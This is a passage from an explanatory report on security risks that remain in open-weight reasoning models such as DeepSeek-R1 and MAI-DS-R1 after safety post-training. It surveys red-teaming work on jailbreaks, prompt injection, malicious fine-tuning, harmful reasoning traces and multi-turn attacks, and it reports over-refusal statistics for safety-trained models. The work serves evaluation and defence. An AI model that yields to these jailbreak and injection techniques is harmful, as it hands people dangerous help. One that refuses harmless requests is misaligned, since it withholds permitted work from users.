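# Security risks that remain in open-weight reasoning models after safety post-training

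## What safety post-training changes, and who can still attack the model

In April 2025, Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, the language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had published three months earlier for anyone to download, run and alter. Microsoft retrained the model to answer questions on topics that the original avoided in line with Chinese government restrictions, and to reduce its harmful output. In the model card, which describes the model's uses, tests and limits, Microsoft wrote that the retraining had addressed certain limitations of the model's outputs, but that "previous limitations and considerations for the model remain, including security considerations".

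Microsoft did not list those considerations. Further down the card, it acknowledged that the model may be vulnerable to adversarial prompts and may produce unsafe content under some conditions, and advised developers to add content moderation and monitor usage. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, the release post by Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), directs readers with broader security questions to a general page, where Microsoft (2025) describes products for threat protection, data security and compliance in applications built on DeepSeek-R1. A company about to install the model would also need to know what retraining can and cannot change inside a model, who might want to attack the retrained model, and how much of the system each attacker can reach.

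### How a reasoning model is made

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces from its input. Training sets their values. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them to produce each token (a word or fragment of a word).

Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which the weights adjust until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its base model was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. At this stage the model learns about chemistry, programming and the methods of fraudsters, along with the other subjects people write about. Post-training comes afterwards and is far smaller. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning,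 the model produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones.

DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to teach reasoning. It rewarded the model for answering mathematics and coding problems correctly and for writing out its working between markers before the final answer. That working is the reasoning trace, and a model trained to produce one is a reasoning model. No part of the reward concerned safety. During this training, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

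Safety came in at a later stage. DeepSeek assembled 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, trained a separate model to tell them apart, and used that model's score as a reward. The score covered the whole response, trace included. The arithmetic helps to show what such training does. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each answer then gets an "advantage":

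$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training shifts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. If a prompt asks for help with a crime and three of sixteen answers are refusals, the refusals score above the group's average and become more common. But the formula only compares answers with one another, so it doesn't measure whether the model could still have written a harmful one. DeepSeek used rewards of this kind, for helpfulness as well as safety, only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because its developers had found that longer use could teach the model to exploit flaws in the scoring.

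Microsoft retrained the model with a further round of post-training, using about 110,000 examples on safety and declining requests and about 350,000 on the blocked topics. Roughly three in four of these examples were meant to make the model answer more.

### Refusals and what lies behind them

Safety post-training means further training an already capable model so that it refuses or avoids harmful output. Hassan and colleagues showed some of the results side by side. When asked for the lyrics of a well-known song, DeepSeek-R1 supplied verse after verse, while MAI-DS-R1 declined on copyright grounds and offered a summary. When asked which cars are easy to steal, and how, MAI-DS-R1 first refused, but then named several vehicles and the general weaknesses that thieves had exploited in them.

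The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites several studies indicating that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, and others indicating that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Post-training mostly changes how the model responds.

Microsoft's project also trained out a reluctance that DeepSeek had trained into the model. DeepSeek-R1 gave a real answer to fewer than a third of Microsoft's prompts on blocked topics, while MAI-DS-R1 gave one to nearly all of them. Microsoft produced the training answers partly with DeepSeek-R1 itself, so much of the missing information was presumably already in the weights. Refusals of dangerous requests are stored in the same weights, and the same kind of training can change them.

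Protective behaviour of this sort, trained into the weights, is a model-level safeguard. System-level safeguards operate outside the model and include content filters, limits on what the model may do, and monitoring of accounts. DeepSeek runs a content filter on its own service. The filter compares each user query with a list of sensitive keywords and sends any matching conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, together with eleven written safety standards. The service uses DeepSeek-V3's verdict to decide whether to withdraw the reply. Guo and colleagues recommend that anyone else offering DeepSeek-R1 as a service build something similar. Microsoft does so on Azure, its cloud platform, where a default set of classifiers screens both prompts and answers, according to the model card published there, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*. The same weights downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing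 models, come without such a filter.

### Three attackers

How much any of this protects depends on what the attacker can touch.

The most familiar attacker is a user who can only type prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse. Refusal training protects against jailbreaks imperfectly, because it makes refusal likely rather than certain. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 evaluation, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave hacking tasks to DeepSeek V4-Pro, a successor to R1. The model occasionally refused, but the testers got past these refusals with a small number of repeat attempts. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that jailbreaks can also draw dangerous plans out of R1, and that better reasoning makes those plans more workable.

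A second attacker reaches the model indirectly, by hiding instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read while working for someone else. This technique is called prompt injection. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop it, because the planted instruction may look ordinary. For example, "Forward this file" is a normal request from the user, but a stranger could use it to steal the file. Learning to recognize harmful subject matter doesn't teach a model to check who gave an instruction. When DeepSeek released R1, the model could not use tools such as search engines, which kept the stakes fairly low. The stakes are higher when a model works as an agent, taking actions such as sending messages or running code.

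The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, measures resistance to these two attackers separately. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated, both against jailbreaks and against agent hijacking (prompt injection that diverts an agent). It also found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing software exploits. A model can therefore resist both attacks comparatively well and still help with something dangerous that its developer did not train it to refuse.

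The third attacker holds the weights and can weaken or remove the refusals through further training, without needing a clever prompt. Fine-tuning a model to strip out refusals or add harmful skills is called malicious fine-tuning. The sources agree unusually closely about this risk. Guo and colleagues conceded that further fine-tuning could compromise the protections of any public model. AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible by someone with the weights. CAISI reported a fairly favourable result for GLM-5.2, but cautioned that users can circumvent an open-weight model's safeguards on their own machines, however robust those safeguards are against prompts. Casper and colleagues make the strongest claim. They argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only aim to make the work onerous. They count thousands of open-weight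 text models that people have already fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and they note that fine-tuning for innocent purposes can also bring out harmful behaviour.

Anyone who has the weights can also distribute an altered copy. People who download it may mean no harm and may trust the file without knowing it was altered.

### What publishing the weights changes

In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguished three kinds of release. With open weights, anyone can download and run the trained model. Open source adds the training data and code, so that others can study or repeat the work. The third kind includes models such as Claude and GPT, which are mostly available only through an interface that their developers control. The difference between open weights and open source matters for security because an open-weight release can leave the training data and development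 history opaque, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* points out. Users can then inspect all the weights without learning how training produced them.

Open weights differ from a closed service in three ways. First, anyone running the model can trivially leave out any filter that sits outside it, though Casper and colleagues still think it is worth publishing a good one alongside the weights. Second, users can change the weights, with the results described above. Third, nobody can recall or patch the copies already in circulation. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If they had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads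 a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have withdrawn the old one.

A closed developer can also watch for misuse, check who its customers are and ban those who break its rules, because it controls access to the model. Some of these measures remain possible when the weights are public, because many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can filter and monitor their own customers. For example, the five most used models in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to hosted AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But a user banned by one host can go to another, or download the model and run it privately.

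The benefits of open weights come largely from the same properties that create the risks. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, which also means the developer cannot see misuse. Users can adapt the model to a narrow task and pay only for computing time. They can also build on it knowing that no provider will alter or retire it, though a dangerous copy stays in circulation for the same reason. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the state of the art, and AISI relies on open weights for part of its own work. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an independent study made possible by that access, found that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe prompts, and found some evidence that it was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3. Microsoft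 was able to create MAI-DS-R1 only because it could modify DeepSeek's weights.

The drawbacks matter more as open-weight models become more capable. If refusals are equally easy to remove from two models, the more capable one poses more risk once they are gone. AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

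### Residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen protections have been applied, so the same weights can carry very different risks depending on the protections around them. In DeepSeek's own safety report, Guo and colleagues rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, comparable to an early version of GPT-4o, and the safety of the same weights with the company's filtering system as superior. Someone who downloads R1 and adds no protections gets the moderate level of safety.

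A usable statement of residual risk therefore has to name the model, its configuration and the attacker. For MAI-DS-R1, the attacker could be a user typing prompts into the Azure version with its default filter on. It could also be someone who emails a company that runs the downloaded weights without a filter and lets the model read incoming email. A third possibility is a stranger who has the weights and some computing power and tampers with the model. Microsoft reported that its retraining cut harmful answers by about half on a standard set of 320 requests. That result applies to a user who openly asks for something harmful. It doesn't measure the risk from the email sender, and for the stranger it covers only the model's behaviour before the tampering.

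## Measuring how much harmful output safety training removed

Retraining halved the model's harmful answers, according to a table in the model card that Microsoft published on Azure. The test used 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of prompts that ask for harmful or unlawful output. In the models' answers, the attack success rate (the share of test cases in which the model produces what the request asked for) fell from 0.441 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.209 for MAI-DS-R1.

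### From rates to counts

Rates to three decimal places look more precise than they are. Converted to counts, they show that DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 141 of the 320 requests and MAI-DS-R1 to 67, which is 74 fewer. Microsoft does not state how many requests fell into each category, but the numbers can be inferred from the rates. Every cybercrime rate in the card is a whole number of responses divided by 52, which implies that the category had 52 requests. The category sizes inferred this way add up to 320, and the harmful answers add up to the published totals.

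| Type of request | Requests | R1 answers | MAI-DS-R1 answers | R1-1776 answers | R1 traces | MAI-DS-R1 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 80 | 60 | 21 | 63 | 37 | 5 |
| Misinformation | 54 | 27 | 17 | 35 | 28 | 14 |
| Illegal activities | 53 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 17 | 1 |
| Cybercrime | 52 | 27 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 16 |
| Chemical and biological | 42 | 15 | 6 | 18 | 21 | 7 |
| Harassment | 21 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
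| Other harmful content | 18 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **All** | **320** | **141** | **67** | **154** | **126** | **43** |
| **All except copyright** | **240** | **81** | **46** | **91** | **89** | **38** |

Copyright requests account for 39 of the 74 harmful answers that disappeared. Refusing to reproduce song lyrics may matter legally to a company, but it is weak evidence of better security. Without the copyright requests, harmful answers fell from 81 to 46 out of 240, a 43% reduction, compared with 52% when those requests are included.

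The requests are also a sample of what people might ask, and another sample would have given somewhat different counts. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. The interval is 39% to 50% for DeepSeek-R1 and 17% to 26% for MAI-DS-R1, using the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. Without copyright, the intervals are 28% to 40% and 15% to 25%. The reduction without copyright is about 15 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 7 to 22. So the retraining very probably reduced harmful answers outside copyright, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

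For cybercrime, the category closest to most people's idea of a security risk, the evidence is much weaker. Harmful answers fell from 27 to 20 of 52. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the fall in the rate and its 95% interval are

$$0.135 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.519 \times 0.481}{52} + \frac{0.385 \times 0.615}{52}} = 0.135 \pm 0.190$$

The true change for cybercrime could be anything from a fall of 32 points to a rise of about 5. If the retraining had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would still occur by chance about one time in six.

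Treating the samples as independent discards some information, because both models faced the same requests. A paired comparison would count how many responses changed from harmful to harmless and how many changed the other way. If seven became harmless and none became harmful, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016). If 17 became harmless and ten became harmful, the totals would be the same, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). Microsoft published only the totals, not the result for each request, so outsiders can't make this comparison.

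Harmful answers to the 42 chemical and biological requests fell from 15 to 6. That change is harder to attribute to chance, but the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 3 to 39 percentage points. In a category as small as harassment, with 21 requests, even zero harmful answers is compatible with a true rate of about 15%.

### Why retraining can move harm either way

Microsoft ran the same test on R1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the AI search company Perplexity had retrained to lift the political censorship. Its answers scored 0.481, or 154 of 320, which is 13 more than the original and a difference small enough to be chance. Both retrained models answered more than 99% of the prompts on blocked topics. Removing the political refusals therefore didn't require giving up on safety, but didn't improve it either. Microsoft's 110,000 safety examples are the obvious explanation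 for the gap between the two retrained models, but Microsoft doesn't report results for a version trained without them, which would have tested that explanation.

All of a model's refusals depend on the same weights, so training it to answer more political questions may also make it slightly more likely to answer dangerous ones. Including safety examples in the training can counteract this.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve versions of the open model OLMo 3, which its developers had saved at successive stages of training and released. On one set of harmful requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. After it had learned to imitate example answers, the rate was 3.0%. The next stage, which trained the model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, raised the rate again. The rate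 was 3.9% for the finished model and 7.6% for the finished reasoning version. For versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the pretrained model, it ranged from 10.3%, when the training rewarded following instructions, to 55.7%, when it covered general tasks. The training data differed between versions, so these figures can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but they show that a safety result from one stage may not hold after the next.

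Reasoning training often makes models less safe. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary model, Qwen-32B-instruct, with three reasoning models built from it. The ordinary model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of test questions, and the reasoning models to between 29.5% and 60.4%. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs, can have a similar effect. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.3 behaved safely in 70.4% of tests involving risky code execution, but in only 43.2% after distillation from DeepSeek-R1. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models, also concluded that post-training and distillation may systematically degrade safety.

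Which model is safer can depend on the subject tested, and an average across subjects can hide this. Zhou and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1 safer than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 on a broad set of policy violations (51.6% safe versus 38.8%) but much less safe in the code tests (49.6% versus 82.2%).

Turning reasoning on or off can change a model's safety results even when the weights stay the same. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. Turning reasoning on raised the rate of unsafe answers in all four by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the increase in the largest model was not quite statistically significant. Anyone reporting a safety score for a model with this switch needs to state whether reasoning was on.

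### Why traces need their own score

A reasoning model can write out how to do something dangerous while it reasons, decide that it should not help, and then refuse in its final answer. Testers who score only the final answer will count that response as safe.

Microsoft scored the traces and answers separately. Outside copyright, DeepSeek-R1 produced more harmful traces than harmful answers, 89 to 81. Including copyright requests reverses the order, with 126 harmful traces and 141 harmful answers, because a model may plan to supply lyrics in its trace but print them in full only in the answer. On chemical and biological requests, 21 of DeepSeek-R1's 42 traces were harmful but only 15 of its answers were, so in at least six cases a harmless answer followed a harmful trace. There may have been more, because Microsoft does not report how traces and answers matched up request by request.

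Retraining also reduced the number of harmful reasoning traces, from 126 to 43. This is a point in Microsoft's favour, because the model could have learned to end with a refusal without changing its reasoning. In cybercrime, though, harmful traces fell only from 20 to 16.

R1-1776 had 104 harmful traces, fewer than DeepSeek-R1. But Microsoft recorded 67 parse errors for its traces, compared with 26 for DeepSeek-R1 and none for MAI-DS-R1. A parse error normally means that the scoring software could not read a usable result, and Microsoft does not explain in the model card how it counted these cases in the rates. If it counted them as harmless, R1-1776's true number of harmful traces could be much higher. Latif and colleagues had a similar problem with VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that produced a readable final answer for only 64% of requests on one test. Counting the missing answers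 as safe would have lowered its unsafe rate from 18.3% to 11.7%, even though the model refused no more requests.

The largest comparison of traces and answers, *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, May 2026), gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models. Two of the 15, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, also scored every trace and answer from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, such as preventing physical harm and protecting privacy. For all 15 models, the average trace scored worse than the average answer. The differences were only 0.002 to 0.028 points, partly because most responses raised little concern.

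Li and colleagues also counted serious failures, those scoring at least 4 on some principle. They call a seriously harmful trace followed by an acceptable answer a leak, and an acceptable trace followed by a seriously harmful answer an escape. DeepSeek-R1 leaked on 0.06% of prompts, or about 25 of the 41,000. The worst model, DeepMath-Zero-7B, leaked on 3.05%. Traces had higher average severity than answers in every model, but escapes were more common than leaks in six of the 15, including both Claude models and the smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Checking only the trace or only the answer would therefore miss some serious failures.

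Models produce an unsafe reasoning trace before a safe answer far more often when every request is openly harmful. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scored the traces and answers of DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions on StrongReject, a set of forbidden requests. An unsafe trace came before a safe answer in 22.4% of responses, and a safe trace came before an unsafe answer in 1.7%.

How much a leak matters depends on who can read the trace. The developer of a closed service can hide it, as OpenAI did with its o-series models. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can read the whole trace, because it is ordinary output text. If the trace contains dangerous instructions, a person running DeepSeek-R1 at home can read them even when the final answer is a refusal. A company hosting the model for its staff or customers can remove the trace before displaying the answer, but the text may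 still pass to other software or remain in the company's logs, where employees can read it.

### How developers train reasoning models to refuse

Ordinary safety training pairs a harmful request with a refusal. For a reasoning model, developers usually add an example of the reasoning that should lead to the refusal, so that the model learns to assess the request first. OpenAI's deliberative alignment method trains the model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) write that this method balances safety and ability better than earlier work but depends on proprietary data and an expensive training process. Much of the public research tries to get similar results more cheaply.

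Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain, the first public dataset of this kind. They had a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 respond five times to each of 50,000 prompts. They kept a prompt only if an automated classifier judged all five responses safe, which left about 40,000 examples. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on SafeChain modestly increased the share of StrongReject's requests it responded to safely, from 36.4% to 53.4%.

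Wang and colleagues used far fewer examples and chose them more strictly. They had DeepSeek-R1 reason about 41,000 harmful requests, each shown with the relevant safety policy, and kept only the responses that another model gave full marks for safety, use of the policy and sound reasoning. From these, they selected 1,000 for variety. Across five distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, training on this set improved safety by an average of 40% and reduced reasoning scores by 1.1%. The 7-billion-parameter version's safety score rose from 45.4% to 93.3%.

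*RealSafe-R1* (2025) reports a harm score of 0.00 on StrongReject's unmodified prompts for an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.19 for the SafeChain equivalent. The RealSafe-R1 models also refused safe requests more often. A test that contains only harmful requests can't measure this over-refusal, since a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, measured both sides. The harmless requests in their test merely resemble dangerous ones.

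| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, no added safety training | 52% | 5% |
| SafeChain | 59% | 2% |
| STAR-1 | 94% | 35% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97% | 65% |
| SAVeR² | 96% | 22% |

SAVeR² is Sun and colleagues' own method, so other researchers should repeat the comparison. Still, the table shows that a safety score can leave out unnecessary refusals. RealSafe-R1 was three points safer than STAR-1 but refused nearly twice as many harmless requests. Microsoft tested whether MAI-DS-R1 would discuss blocked political topics, but its model card reports no broader test of whether the model refuses harmless requests.

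SAVeR² uses reinforcement learning in which a grading model gives separate rewards for assessing the request's safety, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning trace and the answer, making the two agree, and offering useful alternatives. Sun and colleagues applied it to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On a benchmark that scores answers and reasoning separately, safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the score for reasoning rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. Before this training, DeepSeek-R1 gave many acceptable answers without reasoning properly about the danger.

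Latif and colleagues tried a simpler method on VibeThinker-3B. At each step, they made 30 copies of the model with small random changes to the weights, scored them, and moved the weights towards those of the better copies while pulling them back towards their starting values. Training used only 30 different prompts. The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, and the model solved just one fewer of 200 mathematics problems. But they ran the training only once and used the same judge model in both training and testing. They had also checked earlier versions on the test prompts, which may have made the result look better than it would on new prompts.

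### Does safety cost reasoning ability?

Huang and colleagues introduced the term "safety tax" for the loss of reasoning ability caused by safety training. They trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 direct refusals, each with a short, fixed reasoning trace. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on 1,000 SafeChain examples instead reduced accuracy only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers were still harmful. They concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

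Other results contradict that conclusion. Wang and colleagues measured a loss of about 1% with STAR-1. Microsoft reports no loss on most of its tests. DeepSeek-R1 and MAI-DS-R1 both scored 73.3% on the AIME mathematics competition, and they scored 86.7% and 87.0%, respectively, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

The origin of the training text may explain part of the disagreement. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that training on examples written by another model disrupts a model's reasoning. They trained s1.1-7B on existing safety datasets, then repeated the training with the same examples rewritten by s1.1-7B in its own words. Before safety training, the model's average reasoning accuracy was 57.8%. Training on direct refusals reduced it to 18.5%, while training on the rewritten refusals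 reduced it only to 48.7% and left the model almost as safe. Rewriting helped much less with the STAR-1 dataset, where accuracy after training was 40.7% with the original examples and 44.1% with the rewritten ones.

This fits the small loss that Wang and colleagues saw, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 examples and all five of their models had learned from DeepSeek-R1. It also fits MAI-DS-R1, which Microsoft retrained on traces and answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. But the experiments also differed in other ways. Huang's and Xie's teams both used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) five times as high as Wang's, which alone might have caused some of the damage.

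Sun and colleagues tackled the loss mathematically. At each step they calculate two directions in which to change the weights: $g_s$, which improves safety, and $g_r$, which improves reasoning. If the two conflict, their inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is negative. The method then removes the conflicting part of the safety direction:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

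If there is no conflict, the safety direction stays the same. Sun and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the safety tax, which is a bit strong. The guarantee is only approximate, since it ignores effects that grow with step size, and it covers only the kinds of reasoning included in training. Their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one coding test, and the full DeepSeek-R1 lost 1.3 points on MMLU. But average scores across their five tests changed little, falling by less than a point in the 7-billion-parameter model and rising slightly in two others.

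*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together but not assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable. That seems right, because some methods halve a model's reasoning scores while others barely change them. Anyone retraining a model therefore needs to rerun the ability tests.

### What direct requests leave out

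A model's score on one set of requests does not predict its score on another. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 44% of the HarmBench requests in Microsoft's test, while Jiang and colleagues, using different requests and a different judge, rated about 15% of its responses to StrongReject unsafe. Microsoft's score also doesn't predict harm in use, because a quarter of the test concerned copyright and real users will ask for a different mix of things.

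Attack success also gives every harmful answer equal weight, so one that names a general weakness can count the same as a workable plan. Zhou and colleagues used separate models to rate how much unsafe answers would help the person asking, and found that those from reasoning models were more helpful than those from comparable models without reasoning. Retraining could halve the number of harmful answers without making the remaining ones less helpful.

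Testing only one response per request can also miss failures, because a user can repeat a request after getting a safe response. Jiang and colleagues sampled five DeepSeek-R1 responses to each of 60 StrongReject requests. Overall, 93.7% of the responses were safe, but all five were safe for only 78.3% of the requests.

Most importantly, Microsoft does not describe any attempt to get around a refusal. People who want harmful help can reword their requests. In Latif and colleagues' tests, the most effective rewording raised one small model's compliance from 13.1% to 91.5%.

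## Testing for misuse through prompts

A user whose request is refused can copy a jailbreak from the internet, adapt one to the model, spread the request over a long conversation, or present harmful work as an ordinary technical task. It makes sense to test direct requests first and then these methods in that order, because each result is a baseline for the next. If a model already answers a third of direct requests, a 35% success rate with a jailbreak is little evidence that the jailbreak had any effect.

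### Direct requests

Direct requests show which subjects the developer trained the model to refuse and which requests it answers without a jailbreak. Compliance also depends on the stated purpose. *Guardrails Under Test* (Adam Hadley, 2026), an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot study in which Tech Against Terrorism sent single requests about terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Changing only the stated reason, from causing harm to doing research, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, agentic planning and autonomous operations.

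In 15% of the responses, the model warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it in full. A tester who only checks whether a response opens with a refusal would count those as safe.

A model that refuses every direct harmful request can still be vulnerable to a determined user. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every such request, but that attacks on it succeeded 98% to 100% of the time.

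### Known public jailbreaks

Testing with public jailbreaks shows what someone with little skill can do by copying other people's work. Soon after DeepSeek released R1, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on it, and all 50 succeeded, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2025, CAISI published results for three DeepSeek models. The most secure, R1-0528, an updated version of R1, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models.

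CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a more thorough test. CAISI wrote 30 single-message requests for help with offensive hacking, including developing exploits, sabotaging systems and evading defences. Many hacking tasks are also legitimate security work, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. It sent the requests first without a jailbreak and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, much as an attacker would. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak.

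With only 30 requests, three full compliances would give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 26%.

CAISI scored compliance and useful detail separately, because a jailbreak may get a response that contains no useful information. It used grading models to check whether each response fully complied with the request, and a rubric written for each question to measure the share of relevant keywords in the response. However, a response can contain all the relevant keywords and still be wrong. With GLM-5.2, the best jailbreak tended to make responses less detailed.

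A score that ignores content can be badly misleading. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. They first counted a success whenever a response contained no standard refusal phrase, which gave a success rate of 96.0%. They then had another language model rate each response from 1 to 5 for how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it was, and combined the ratings as

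$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Counting only scores above 0.5 as successes, the same attack succeeded 2.7% of the time. The disagreement doesn't by itself prove which judge was right, but for one target model, 31 of the 50 final responses had simply translated the request back into English.

CAISI also tested the models on sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered them less often than the other Chinese models did, but more often and in more detail than the US models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without extra filters, as someone hosting it privately might, but left the US developers' filters on, so the comparison with the US models reflects those filters as well as the weights.

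CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only what prompts can achieve, and people who have the weights can also remove the model's refusals. The result for known jailbreaks is also a lower bound because developers can train a model to resist published jailbreaks, and a model that passes may still be vulnerable to new ones.

### Attacks adapted to the model

An adaptive attacker reads the model's refusals and revises the prompt. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Milad Nasr and others on 12 defences. Fixed attacks often had a success rate near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

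The results of prompt testing depend heavily on how much testers let an attack search for a prompt that works. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that places it in a fictional scenario. On the model Vicuna-7B, rewriting led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 responses per request and the fictional scenario only one. When both could generate at most five, rewriting trailed by 50 percentage points. Rewriting could also run fewer separate searches in the second comparison, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

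A pass therefore means only that particular testers failed with the number of attempts, time and tools they had. Without knowing all three, a reader can't tell whether the model was robust or the testers gave up early.

### Long conversations

A user can begin a long conversation with harmless questions and approach the harmful part gradually, so that no single message looks alarming. Chang and colleagues, at Cisco, compared eight open-weight models, not all of them reasoning models, on single prompts and on conversations.

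| Model | Success with single prompts | Success in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% |
| **Average** | **13.11%** | **64.21%** |

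Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, though the rates in the table give a range of 1.7 to 8.5 times. They attribute Gemma's small increase to Google's emphasis on safety. Gemma was also very small, with about a billion weights, so it may have been less able to follow a complicated request.

The single-prompt test used 1,024 prompts per model, with no follow-up. The multi-turn test used 96 harmful aims and five strategies for pursuing them, in 499 conversations that averaged five to ten turns. The number of conversations per model isn't reported, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, both wrote the attacker's messages and judged the results. A stronger attacker might have succeeded more often, and a better judge might have rejected some of the apparent successes.

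The difference between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length, because the attacker in a conversation could also adapt to each reply and had several chances to succeed. *MultiBreak* (2026) supports the general finding with a closer comparison of single prompts and conversations that had the same harmful aims. Messages that looked harmless alone worked as attacks when combined, and attacks succeeded more often as the number of turns increased.

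*MT-JailBench* (2026) found that the measured success of multi-turn attacks varies substantially with the judge, because judges disagree about when partial progress counts as success. The length of the test also matters, since a model that passes a ten-turn test may still fail on the twentieth turn. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that testers report the maximum number of turns, whether they reset the conversation between trials, whether the attacker could see hidden policy signals, and whether success required one harmful response or a completed task.

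### Harmful work presented as an ordinary task

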